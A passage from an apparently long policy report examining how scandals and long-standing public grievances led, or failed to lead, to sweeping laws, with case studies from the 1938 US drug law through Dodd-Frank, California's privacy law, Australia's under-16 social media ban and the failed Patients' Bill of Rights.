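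The bill then spent five years in Congress. The industries it affected sold roughly ten billion dollars' worth of goods a year, and almost every member of the House had some of their firms in his or her district. Newspapers and magazines feared losing advertising revenue. Cavers largely blames that fear for their silence, and notes that the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The FDA could not legally spend money on lobbying, so it put together what a reporter named the "Chamber of Horrors", an exhibition of dangerous or fraudulent products that it had little or no power to stop.

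Yet the bill did not lack votes. The Senate passed versions of it in May 1935 and March 1937, and the House passed one in June 1936 by 151 to 27. Cavers says there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. Manufacturers worried that killing the bill outright would make customers suspicious of their products, so they tried to weaken it instead. Three disputes took up most of the time:

- **Seizures.** The FDA could seize a suspect product in many places at once. Makers of packaged medicines wanted to limit it to a single seizure in most cases of false labelling, and in 1935 the Senate sided with them by 44 to 29.
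- **Advertising.** The drafters wanted the FDA to police advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already had that job and lobbied hard to keep it, although the worst it could do to a first offender was order the firm to stop. The 1936 bill died when the House rejected a compromise by 190 to 70.
- **Court review.** Apple growers, whose sprays left lead and arsenic on the fruit, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on poison residues.

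In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and checked the result only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. The medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* counts 105 deaths. FDA staff tracked down nearly all of the 240 gallons, but they had the power to seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", a word reserved for solutions in alcohol, and it contained none.

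The FDA's history holds that public outcry over the deaths both reshaped the bill's drug provisions and drove the bill through Congress. The evidence for the first claim is good. None of the earlier versions would necessarily have prevented the disaster, because they mostly let the FDA act against a drug already on sale. The drafters of 1933 were told to keep the FDA a policing agency. Cavers believed that licensing would have protected consumers much better, but that Congress would not have accepted anything so ambitious. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill that barred a new drug from interstate trade unless experts generally recognised it as safe or the government had found that it was not unsafe. The Senate passed it without debate on 5 May 1938. A similar House text went into the main bill, which gave the FDA what Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* calls its most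 important power, the ability to keep new drugs off the market.

The claim that outcry drove the whole bill through is much weaker. The House had the bill throughout a special session in the autumn of 1937 and did not act. The dispute over advertising, which had killed the bill two years earlier, ended in March 1938, when Congress gave the FTC what it wanted in another law. Then the apple growers won a clause that would have let any of more than eighty district courts suspend a regulation for the whole country. The secretary of agriculture warned that keeping the old law would be better than passing the new one with this clause, but the House passed the bill with the clause on 1 June, more than seven months after the deaths. Negotiators from the two chambers softened the clause, and Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June.

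Congress gave way to apple growers on poison, which it would hardly have done under intense public pressure. Cavers doubted that the public was paying attention. Five months after the law passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. Cavers worked on the bill and admits to bias, but the sequence of votes supports this account. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, makes the more modest claim that the deaths "hastened" a law whose main disputes had mostly been settled. That seems about right for the timing, though it dates the settlement a little early.

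Someone also had to use the deaths to argue for new powers. Melnick (2011), in *Power to the People or to the Professionals?*, reviews Daniel Carpenter's later history of the FDA, which rejects the idea that outside shocks formed the agency. In Carpenter's account, officials used well-publicised events to win powers they already wanted. Most of those who died were African-American men taking the drug for venereal disease, but FDA officials shifted attention to a photogenic white girl from Oklahoma. *Time* magazine had reported in the first weeks that most victims had gonorrhoea, so the public could easily have seen the disaster differently.

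Seven years earlier, in 1930, an adulterated ginger extract, which people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed thousands of Americans. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* reports that neighbours and even some victims blamed the victims' own irresponsibility. A victims' association that claimed 30,000 members asked for federal compensation and got none, and policy did not change. The victims had no sympathetic public face, and no bill was waiting in Congress, since Tugwell's group did not begin drafting until 1933. This comparison does not show which of the two explains the outcome, but the number of people harmed clearly did not decide it.

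### The vehicle safety law of 1966

Cars had been killing Americans in large numbers for decades before Congress regulated their design. Manufacturers blamed crashes on careless drivers, and most officials agreed, so governments concentrated on driver education, policing and better roads. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that manufacturers were also responsible, because they knew how to build cars that would injure people less in a crash and chose not to.

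General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's life. The press exposed the investigation in March 1966, and the company's president apologised to Nader at a Senate hearing. That September President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to set safety standards for new cars.

In March 1966, a dispute about engineering, which few voters could judge, became a story about a giant corporation spying on its critic. The roads had not suddenly become more dangerous, but people now had evidence about the company's character, which is the kind of news that should matter most in Di Tella and Dubra's model of anger.

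It is less certain that the exposure produced the law. A Senate subcommittee began questioning car makers about safety in 1965, before Nader's book came out, and Johnson had proposed a bill before General Motors admitted to investigating Nader. Carpenter and Sin say only, in passing, that Nader's work "purportedly" led to the new rules. However, Johnson's proposal would have let the government decide whether to set standards, and Congress made them compulsory. So the scandal probably did more to strengthen the law than to bring it about, much as the Elixir deaths had in 1938.

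### The Do Not Call registry of 2003

Telemarketing is the odd case here. People were annoyed by strangers calling at dinner to sell them things, but nobody had died and no company had been disgraced. In 1991 Congress passed a law restricting such calls and allowed the Federal Communications Commission to set up a national list of people who did not want them. The commission instead told each company to keep its own list, so a household had to object to every caller separately.

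The FTC, a different agency, later created a national do-not-call registry under its own rules and opened it to the public in summer 2003. People registered tens of millions of numbers within months. In September, shortly before telemarketers had to comply, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that Congress had never given the FTC authority to create the registry. Within days, both chambers passed a law granting that authority, with almost no votes against.

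This was the fastest response of the five, but it is a weaker example of built-up frustration than it first appears. The government had already dealt with the grievance, and the court ruling was about to take the remedy away. The 2003 statute added no new duties, so it was not a sweeping rule by this report's definition. The FTC's own rule comes closer, although it exempted charities and political campaigns. No scandal or disaster preceded that rule, and it came about through an agency official's patience rather than the public outrage described in the tragedy story.

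The registry illustrates one of the mechanisms from the threshold models. Members of Congress usually have to guess how many voters care about a minor annoyance, but in this case they could see how many had signed up. A second judge then ruled against the registry on free-speech grounds, a problem that a statute could not easily fix, and the registry survived because an appeals court disagreed.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002

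Enron, an energy-trading company that had hidden large debts from investors, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. The House passed a fairly mild accounting bill in April 2002. Senator Paul Sarbanes of Maryland was preparing a stricter one, with an independent board to oversee auditors, and his committee approved it in June.

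House Republicans opposed the stricter approach. Later in June, the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. The opposition gave way, and President George W. Bush signed a law close to Sarbanes's version at the end of July. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee cite the episode as a case in which scandal overcame firm resistance within weeks.

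The Enron scandal led senators to hold hearings and write a strict bill, and WorldCom's collapse seems to have determined when it passed. Lobbyists might still have weakened the bill if the second scandal had not come so soon. Few reformers get two scandals six months apart, so this sequence is a poor guide to what a single scandal can do.

The grievance was also young. In 1998 Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, publicly attacked companies for manipulating their earnings. In 2000 he tried to stop auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, and settled for a weaker rule after the large accounting firms fought back. This gives a documented complaint and a failed reform, but the complaint was only three years old when Enron collapsed. Congressional investigators had criticised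 the big auditors in the 1970s, but counting from then would stretch the meaning of "grievance", because the general public had hardly any opinion about auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley was quick and sweeping, but on a strict reading it does not meet the five-year test.

*Banklash* also reports the legal scholar Roberta Romano's view that it is an iron law of American finance that regulation passes quickly after a scandal or crisis, on too little information. She calls the remedies that interest groups push at such moments "off-the-rack". Whether or not hasty financial laws turn out badly, her description fits Sarbanes's bill, which was already drafted when WorldCom collapsed.

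### The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, credit markets froze, and the government began rescuing other financial firms with public money. Even after a trigger this large, Congress took until July 2010 to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which, among other things, tightened supervision of large banks, restricted their trading on their own account, and created an agency to protect borrowers.

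In *Billionaire Backlash*, summarised in Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that the crash was not enough to get the bill passed. In April 2010 it was stuck in the Senate, where Republicans were using the filibuster, the rule that lets a minority block a vote, to demand concessions. On 27 April Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives for eleven hours. He read out internal emails in which employees had called an investment they were selling to clients a "shitty deal", and asked David Viniar, the chief financial officer, how he felt when he heard this. Viniar replied that it was "very unfortunate to have on email". The filibuster ended almost overnight.

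Levin was lucky as well as theatrical. Culpepper, interviewed by Grossmann (2026) in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, says that Goldman handed over some two million emails on the assumption that nobody would get through them, but Levin's staff did. Few people understood the conflicts of interest in selling packaged mortgage debt, but the emails made the problem easy for anyone to follow. They showed that Goldman had expected the market to fall and had sold its clients what it wanted to get rid of.

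Culpepper and Lee write that the hearing changed nobody's mind in Congress about the bill itself, only about how much opposing it would hurt them politically. This claim about salience matches the friction model, which predicts that legislators' behavior changes more than opinions do at a trigger. The other half of their account fits the model badly. Culpepper says that people gradually lost their focused anger after the crash and that it "had to be reignited". If so, the pressure from the largest financial crisis in seventy years had begun to fade in about eighteen months, too quickly for a backlog that had been building for a long time.

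The hearing may deserve less credit, for several reasons. The House had already passed its own version of the reform in December 2009, without Levin's help. The SEC had sued Goldman for fraud earlier in April, so the bank was in the headlines before its executives testified. Republicans said they let the debate begin because negotiations had produced assurances against future bailouts, and the Senate soon removed a rescue fund they had attacked. Democrats held 59 of the 100 Senate seats and needed very little Republican support. All but three Republican senators voted against the final law, which suggests that opposing it had not become so politically risky.

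*Banklash* acknowledges that much of the research on reform after the crisis explains it through bargaining among interest groups. Culpepper gives some evidence for that view in the interview with Grossmann, saying that the bill could not have got through Congress without the exemptions that small community banks had from the beginning. Local banks exist in every district, as drug makers and apple growers did in the 1930s, so winning their consent mattered more than embarrassing emails. Scholars who favor the bargaining explanation would also point out that a Democratic president and large Democratic majorities made some reform likely once the crash had happened.

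These accounts are largely compatible. The crash and the 2008 election made a law likely, and the deals with small banks made it possible to pass. The hearing helped end a delay that might have ended anyway, though with a weaker bill. Culpepper says the final text became much more aggressive on banks' trading for their own profit, an issue Levin worked on. That effect is real but smaller than rescuing the law. The dispute will stay open as long as the evidence is mainly the order of events in one week of April, when the lawsuit, the hearing and the negotiations overlapped.

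### Does a longer grievance bring a larger law?

The table gives the five facts for each case. Where two events could count as the trigger, it gives both.

| Law | Years of documented grievance | Earlier failed bills or rules | Trigger | Time from trigger to enactment | Who had the text ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug law, 1938 | About 10, from the first best-seller | Four earlier versions of Copeland's bill, plus rival bills | Elixir deaths, autumn 1937 | About 8 months | FDA and allies, from 1933; the new-drug clause came after the deaths |
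| Vehicle safety, 1966 | Decades of road deaths; a shorter public complaint about car design | Congress had passed only minor laws | Exposure of General Motors, March 1966 | About 6 months | The Johnson administration, in a weaker form |
| Do Not Call, 2003 | At least 12, from the law of 1991 | A national list that regulators declined to create | Court ruling, September 2003 | Days | The FTC, whose registry already existed |
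| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | About 3, mostly among regulators | Levitt's auditing rule of 2000, which passed only in a weaker form | Enron, December 2001, or WorldCom, June 2002 | About 8 months, or about 5 weeks | Sarbanes's committee, after Enron |
| Dodd-Frank, 2010 | Under 2 for the bailouts; longer for abusive mortgages | A mortgage bill that passed the House in 2007 and died in the Senate | Crash of September 2008, or hearing of April 2010 | About 22 months, or under 3 | The House, the Treasury and Senate committees, from 2009 |

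Only the drug and vehicle laws clearly meet the definitions of an abrupt and sweeping rule. The Do Not Call statute restored a rule that an agency had already made. The grievance behind Sarbanes-Oxley had too short a history. Dodd-Frank is abrupt if the hearing triggered it but far too slow if the crash did, so anyone who uses it as an example first has to establish that the hearing was the trigger.

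Under the backlog model, longer waits should bring larger laws, but these cases do not support that. Telemarketing had annoyed people for over a decade before it led to a do-not-call list with generous exemptions. Complaints about auditors, mostly from specialists, had been public for about three years when they led to a new regulator and new duties for every company listed on an American stock exchange. Dodd-Frank was the broadest of the laws, and the public anger behind it was less than two years old. Five cases cannot establish a correlation, and there is no agreed way to measure the size of a law. All five grievances also ended in laws, so they cannot show how many others of the same age led nowhere. Still, the ranking is close to the reverse of what the model predicts, which suggests that the length of the wait did not matter much.

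The history of the drug bill suggests that this was partly because time gave opponents as well as reformers a chance to work. Copeland's original text let the government set several grades of quality for foods, and magazine publishers fought this because it threatened the advertising of branded goods. He dropped the grades in 1934. The bill later lost FDA control of advertising and part of the agency's power to seize products. It covered less after those five years, even though complaints may have grown. Copeland's allies had to fight to keep what was left from being bargained away, rather than clearing a whole backlog of complaints at once.

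A ready text is a better explanation. In all five cases, someone had written a bill, or in the FTC's case a working rule, before the final event. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), Culpepper says that nearly every reform he and Lee studied involved a person who had been "banging on for years about some solution" and seized the moment when it came. Nader and the FDA's officials fit that description. So does Elizabeth Warren, who was a law professor when she proposed an agency for borrowers in a 2007 article, *Unsafe at Any Rate*, its title adapted from Nader's. Sarbanes's committee does not fit, because it wrote its bill in the few months between Enron and WorldCom. Neither does Senator Beveridge with his 1906 meat bill.

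The triggers' most reliable effect was to toughen bills that were already pending. The drug bill gained its control over new drugs after the Elixir deaths, Congress made Johnson's optional car standards compulsory, and the limits on banks' own trading became stricter after Levin's hearing. In each case a law of some kind was already likely, and the trigger gave a new opportunity to people who wanted more than a minimum. Comparing the text from the day before the scandal with the text the president signed reveals this effect, which a researcher who asks only whether a bill passed will miss.

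## Privacy and children's social media: sudden rules for digital platforms

Like the drug and car safety laws, California's 2018 privacy law grew out of a proposal that predated the scandal, but this time the law was milder than the proposal. Legislators passed it to keep the original proposal off the ballot.

### California's privacy law of 2018

Californians had complained for decades about the collection of personal data. According to *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), a later initiative, voters added a right to privacy to the state constitution in 1972 because of growing data collection, and the legislature then passed several narrower privacy laws. In 2017 Assemblymember Ed Chau tried to restrict what internet providers could do with their customers' data through a bill, AB 375. The bill reached the Senate floor, but a senator had it moved to the inactive file on 16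 September, according to LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018).

*California Privacy Legislation* (Ringrose and Greenberg, 2020) repeats a report that Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, became interested in privacy through a conversation with a former Google engineer at a cocktail party. On 12 October 2017, he and two allies filed a ballot initiative. In California, a proposal with enough signatures goes to the voters and becomes law if a majority approves it. The group had 180 days to collect 365,880 signatures.

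Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Only about 270,000 people had installed the quiz, but Facebook let its maker collect information about their friends as well. The *Guardian* reported the basic facts in December 2015, to little effect. In March 2018 a former employee, Christopher Wylie, described the scheme to newspapers in Britain and the United States, and the next month Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The misuse of data was no worse than it had been in 2015, but Donald Trump, a client of the firm, had since become president, and an insider was now speaking publicly.

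The scandal clearly helped the campaign. Facebook stopped funding the opposition to the initiative in the week of Zuckerberg's testimony, and the law's findings mention Cambridge Analytica by name (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2018). Mactaggart's group gathered 625,000 signatures, according to IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018). But the group had filed the initiative five months before the scandal, and Mactaggart spent millions of dollars on it, so it might well have reached the ballot anyway.

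A deadline then forced the legislature to act. Mactaggart could withdraw the initiative only until 28 June, and on 21 June he reportedly agreed to do so if the legislature passed an acceptable law first. That day the Senate took Chau's bill off the inactive file and began rewriting it. Senators made the last changes on 25 June. The Assembly's rules would have delayed its vote until 30 June, after the deadline, so members suspended them, with 22 voting against the suspension. On 28 June the Senate passed the bill by 36 to 0, the Assembly passed it by 73 to 0, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it.

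The unanimous vote owed a lot to companies' fear of the ballot initiative, although unanimity would usually suggest overwhelming public pressure. Ringrose and Greenberg explain that the legislature would have found a voter-approved law much harder to amend. IVN cites some accounts that technology and telecoms firms were ready to spend $100 million to defeat the initiative. The law firm Manatt, in *California Governor Signs Sweeping New Privacy Legislation* (2018), called the bill more workable for businesses. The initiative would have forbidden companies to charge more or provide a worse service when customers refused to let them sell their data, but the bill was looser on this point.

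In terms of the friction model, the initiative let Mactaggart bypass the legislature's vetoes. Unlike Harvey Wiley and the drafters of the 1938 drug law, he could open a policy window himself, on a date he knew in advance.

Lobbying resumed once the first ballot initiative was no longer a threat. The legislature corrected drafting errors and changed some exemptions in 2018, then passed five more amending bills in 2019, including one that created an exemption for employee data. Mactaggart responded with a second initiative. Voters approved it as Proposition 24 in November 2020, creating a state agency to enforce the privacy law (California Legislature, 2024).

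The European Union adopted its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, on 14 April 2016, after four years of drafting and negotiation. It took effect on 25 May 2018, about ten weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, but it was not a response to that scandal. If any scandal helped it along, it was Edward Snowden's disclosure of American surveillance in 2013. Culpepper and colleagues, who later used coverage of Cambridge Analytica in a survey experiment, rightly cite California's law and two newer EU laws as evidence that some governments have taken on large technology firms since the scandal.

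### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia created a commissioner for children's online safety in 2015, mainly to deal with cyberbullying, so parents had been complaining for at least nine years when parliament banned under-16s from holding social media accounts. Parents also worried about sexual approaches from strangers and apps that children could not stop using. The government was reluctant to require age checks, and in 2023 it declined to impose them even for online pornography, saying the technology was not ready.

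The mood changed in 2024 with *The Anxious Generation*, a best-seller in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blamed smartphones and social media for teenagers' declining mental health and proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said that his wife read it and told him to do something. His state commissioned a former chief justice to draft a law, while newspapers and bereaved parents campaigned. The federal government adopted the idea and introduced its own bill in late November 2024. A committee took public submissions for about a day, and Parliament passed the bill with support from both main parties little more than a week after it was introduced.

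No scandal or disaster set this off, so Haidt's book is the only candidate for a trigger. The historian Jennifer Burns, writing in a forum introduced by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, suggests that people might one day rank it with *The Jungle*. The two books received comparable attention, but Roosevelt's investigators could check Sinclair's claims on the spot, whereas researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers.

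The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. It doesn't penalise children or their parents. Parliament left the details to the online safety regulator, eSafety, which issued its guidance in September 2025, less than three months before the ban took effect on 10 December.

| | California privacy law, 2018 | Australian minimum age, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
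| Years of documented grievance | 46, from the constitutional amendment of 1972 | At least 9, from the creation of the commissioner |
| Earlier failed bills or rules | Chau's bill on internet providers, 2017 | Age checks for pornography, which the government declined to require in 2023 |
| Trigger | Cambridge Analytica, March 2018, or the ballot deadline | Haidt's book, March 2024, if a book counts |
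| Time from trigger to enactment | Just over 3 months from the scandal; a week from the deal | About 8 months |
| Who had the text ready | Mactaggart's group, from October 2017 | South Australia had a draft, for under-14s; the federal government wrote its own |

California's law is both abrupt and sweeping by this report's definitions. Australia's law is sweeping, since it covers ten major platforms, but it is abrupt only if Haidt's book was its trigger.

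### Compliance and effects so far

The platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, as eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports. That sounds like near-total compliance for a country of Australia's size, but many children had several accounts, some of them unused. Surveys are a better guide:

- eSafety asked 898 parents in January and February 2026. The share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7 per cent before the ban to 31.3 per cent after it. Where a child had previously been on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok, about seven in ten still had the account.
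- A separate evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed children aged 10 to 15 as well as parents. The share of children with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent in about three months.

Parents may know less than they think about their children's social media use, which could explain part of the difference. In the evaluation, the share of parents unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent, so the ban may have made some of this use less visible to parents.

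Children's use of restricted platforms has fallen much less than the number who hold accounts. In the same evaluation, 81.5 per cent of children had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). Some of this use is legal, because the law covers accounts and anyone can watch YouTube without one. Perrino (2026) overlooks this distinction in *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* when he writes that more than 80 per cent of under-16s kept using social media accounts. A study in the *British Medical Journal* found a similar figure, 85 per cent, but news reports differ on whether its subjects were aged 12 to 15 or 12 to 17, so it may include children too old for the ban, which applies only to under-16s.

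Children have rarely needed elaborate methods to get around the rule. Half of those who still had an account told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2 per cent said it had estimated their age wrongly. Some platforms let children repeat the same age test until they passed. Perrino notes that only 7 per cent of children reported using a virtual private network to hide their location.

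Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, offline activities or problematic use, and 65.4 per cent thought the ban had not affected them. They used messaging services and video games more often than before. The clearest shift was in how common they thought social media use was, with the share who said that most children their age use it falling from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent. These changes are small and were measured over three months with no comparison group. It is also hard to judge a ban's effect on wellbeing while most children are still on the platforms.

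Enforcement has been slow. eSafety began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and aimed to decide on action by mid-2026. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced that the government would sue over all five platforms, as The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026) reports. In November the High Court heard two constitutional challenges, one from a rights group and one from Reddit. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 49.5 million Australian dollars, although the government had said in June that it would double it.

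### Which countries followed

Governments have introduced age restrictions without waiting for these results. The OECD's *The push for social media age restrictions is spreading fast* (2026) counted three countries with restrictions in force in April 2026 and 22 with proposals. By mid-October, Perrino counted seven with restrictions in force and more than 60 exploring them. The two counts may use different definitions, so the growth is approximate. Perrino names eleven countries that have passed or implemented a national restriction: Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Vietnam.

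Some governments have taken a different approach from Australia's. China has tightened limits on minors' access in stages, and Brazil requires platforms to link under-16s' accounts to those of their parents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have rejected a full ban. The European Commission has proposed a ban for under-13s and restrictions for under-15s.

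France passed a social media ban for under-15s on 21 July 2026, but the Constitutional Council struck it down on 14 August, about two weeks before it was due to start. According to *法国宪法委员会否决15岁以下社媒禁令*, a report by 罗 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the council accepted that protecting children was a legitimate aim, but found that the ban covered too many services without regard to their actual risks. It also objected that every user would have to prove their age without adequate privacy safeguards. President Emmanuel Macron wants parliament to adopt a new version by spring 2027.

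### What is different about digital products

Unlike the angry customers Di Tella and Dubra describe, who stop buying, social media users complain but keep using the platforms. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2020 that this loyalty gives platforms a kind of power that lobbying cannot provide, because politicians fear the users who would object to losing a convenient service. In 2015, for example, New York's mayor proposed a limit on Uber's growth. Uber added an app feature showing riders the long waits they could expect under the limit, and the city shelved the plan.

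Culpepper and Thelen argue that the alliance between platforms and their users weakens when people start to think as citizens instead of customers. The Cambridge Analytica scandal plausibly had that effect by connecting a trivial quiz to a presidential election. It also helped that privacy laws don't take anything away from users. Californians could tell a company to stop selling their data and keep using its product, so the companies could not mobilise users over the loss of a service.

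The harms are also diffuse. Most of the people in Cambridge Analytica's files could not point to anything they had lost, unlike the families bereaved by the Elixir deaths. Almost everyone can share a complaint of this kind without treating it as a priority. The Niskanen Center cites Pew surveys in which half of Americans consistently wanted more regulation of technology companies and nearly 80 per cent thought social media companies had too much power, yet Congress still has not passed a comprehensive law to regulate them. In California, one rich man paid for a campaign about a grievance that few voters would have organised around on their own.

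One jurisdiction's rules can sometimes make up for this inaction elsewhere. A global company may find it cheaper to apply the strictest privacy rule everywhere, and Microsoft extended the main European rights to all its customers in 2018. A platform can easily confine age checks to Australia, so age limits spread when other governments copy the law. The OECD thinks Australia's choice of 16 became the reference point for the debate abroad. A government also needs enough leverage to make a platform obey. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to comply with its demand for identity checks.

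### Why protecting children worked better

Rules that take a popular product away from its users ought to be the hardest to pass, because those users can usually vote. Australia's under-16 social media ban applies to people too young to vote and lets their parents and other adults keep their accounts, so platforms lack their usual allies. About two in three Australian parents supported the ban, both before it began and three months later.

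A ban could also solve a problem that parents cannot solve individually. A child who is the only one without an account may miss out on friendships, so parents give in because other parents have. This argument is persuasive, but the Australian data support it only moderately. Before the ban, 43.3 per cent of children agreed that those without social media were missing out, but only 22.6 per cent of parents said they felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed. The share of parents who felt this pressure fell to 17.3 per cent after three months.

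People who dislike platforms want different things, such as more privacy, less misinformation, less censorship or smaller companies, so a law that satisfies some of them will annoy others. A minimum age is a simpler rule that can be stated in one sentence, and few politicians want to explain a vote against protecting children. That reluctance is not always enough to pass a law. The US Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but it did not pass the House.

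Governments can also adopt a minimum age instead of broader rules. UNICEF (2026) found that almost a third of current proposals came without wider regulation of platforms, and warned that age limits alone might not address the causes of harm. For example, a platform that excluded every child under 16 could still show the same feed to 17-year-olds and adults.

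## Grievances that brought no sweeping rules

Nearly all the cases so far ended in a law, so they cannot show how often public frustration leads to one, a problem statisticians call selection bias. A historian might find that each of ten sweeping laws followed a scandal. The ten case histories would look the same whether the period had twenty scandals of that size, half of which brought a law, or a thousand, of which 1 per cent did.

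In his and Culpepper's interview with Grossmann, Taeku Lee concedes that if researchers pooled every scandal, the effect "might not be that big". He and Culpepper study the exceptions to learn what is possible, which is a sensible way to advise reformers but doesn't show how likely reform is. Lee also suggests that discontent grows each time a scandal brings no reform, making reform more likely the next time, but this would mean that no failure could count against the theory.

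A fair test would need

- a list of grievances drawn up without regard to how they ended, for example from old polls or complaint records;
- triggers chosen for the harm they did or the coverage they got, not for what followed;
- the same follow-up period for every trigger;
- similar places or years without a trigger, because some laws would have passed anyway;
- a record of whether each new law tightened the rules or loosened them.

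A study of mass shootings and gun laws comes fairly close. The evidence on grievances against industries consists mostly of single cases, and the revolt against managed care is one of the best documented.

### The revolt against managed care

In the 1990s, American employers moved their workers from traditional health insurance to managed care, mainly to save money. Traditional insurance mostly paid for whatever doctors ordered, while in managed care the insurer tries to control what treatment patients get. The strictest plans, health maintenance organizations or HMOs, typically limited patients to certain doctors and required a referral to see a specialist. Many plans also used *prior authorization*, which meant the insurer had to approve a treatment before the patient received it. Traditional plans covered about half of insured workers in the early 1990s and 7 per cent by 2001, according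 to *Patient Protection and Managed Care*, a briefing for Congress (Hearne and Chaikind, 2002).

Patients had mixed feelings about this at first. The *Kaiser/Harvard National Survey of Americans' Views on Managed Care* (1997), a poll by the health research foundation KFF and Harvard University, found that 64 per cent of people in the most restrictive plans gave their own plan an A or a B. But 61 per cent of the same group worried that if they fell ill, their plan would care more about saving money than about the best treatment. A year later, KFF's *Kaiser/Harvard Survey of Americans on the Consumer Protection Debate* (1998) found that opinion had become more negative.

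| Share of Americans who | 1997 | August 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| think managed care plans do a bad job | 21% | 36% |
| are very worried that their plan puts saving money first | 18% | 33% |
| want the government to protect patients, after hearing the case for and against | 52% | 65% |
| want patients to be able to sue their plan | 64% | 73% |

By then, 30 per cent said that a health plan had refused treatment or payment for something a doctor had recommended to them or someone they knew. Republicans, Democrats and independents supported a patient protection law almost equally, at 77 to 79 per cent.

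Support for the law fell from 78 to 40 per cent when pollsters said that it might add $200 a year to a family's premium. Managed care was also only a moderate priority for voters. About a third of respondents called it important to their vote, twice as many as said so of tobacco regulation, but 47 per cent said so of education.

In *Understanding the Managed Care Backlash*, Blendon (1998), the Harvard pollster who worked on both surveys, gives two main reasons for the revolt: many people reported problems with their plans, and the public saw threatening and dramatic events in managed care. In the 1997 poll, two thirds of Americans thought that HMOs often or sometimes held back a child's cancer treatment, which few people could have known from experience. Yet most critics of managed care said that they had formed their views from their own experience or that of family and friends, and only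 18 per cent in 1998 credited the media. People may misjudge where their fears come from.

State legislators responded quickly, introducing more than a thousand bills, according to the journal's prologue to Blendon's article. When the press reported that insurers were refusing to pay for more than a day in hospital after a birth, 27 states passed laws on maternity stays within a year, and Congress passed a narrow one in 1996. *Managed care; where do we go from here?* counts 39 states that passed broader patient protection acts between 1994 and 1998. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States forging ahead on healthcare measures* (1999) reports that only seven states had no comprehensive law by July 1999. Texas went furthest in 1997, when it passed the first statute that let patients sue a managed care company for malpractice, according to the trade magazine Managed Care.

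Many of these laws were sweeping within their own states, so the revolt failed only at the federal level. That failure still mattered because a federal law on employee benefits, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), has a *pre-emption* clause, which overrides state law. States could regulate the insurance that employers bought for their workers, but state insurance laws largely did not apply to employers that "self-insured" by paying for their workers' care themselves. Hearne and Chaikind put the number of people in self-insured plans at about 56 million. ERISA also gave patients no money damages in court, so a worker whose self-insured plan wrongly refused a treatment had neither the state's protections nor much prospect of compensation for the harm.

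### How the Patients' Bill of Rights died

Only Congress could close this gap, and it nearly did so twice. In 1999 the House and Senate each passed a patient protection bill but could not agree on a common text. In 2001 the Senate passed its Patients' Bill of Rights on 29 June by 59 to 36, and the House passed a different version on 2 August by 226 to 203. No Republican voted against the House bill and only five Democrats voted for it, according to PBS NewsHour's *House Approves Patients' Rights Bill* (2001).

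The two bills agreed on most of what patients had complained about. Both guaranteed payment for emergency care that a sensible person would think necessary, direct access to some specialists, and a right to discuss treatment freely with a doctor. They differed over lawsuits. The Senate would have let patients sue in state courts for as much as state law allowed, while the House capped damages for pain and suffering at $1.5 million and allowed punitive damages only if an insurer defied an outside review panel. In *Statement on Senate Action on Patients' Bill of Rights Legislation*, President Bush (2001) refused to sign the Senate's version, saying it put "the interests of trial lawyers before the interest of patients".

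The attacks of 11 September 2001 took away the pressure to compromise. In January 2002, Blendon called the bill "a casualty of Sept. 11" in KFF Health News' *Prospects Dim for Renewed Patients’ Rights Debate on Capitol Hill*. But the two chambers had failed in much the same way after 1999, with no national emergency to distract them.

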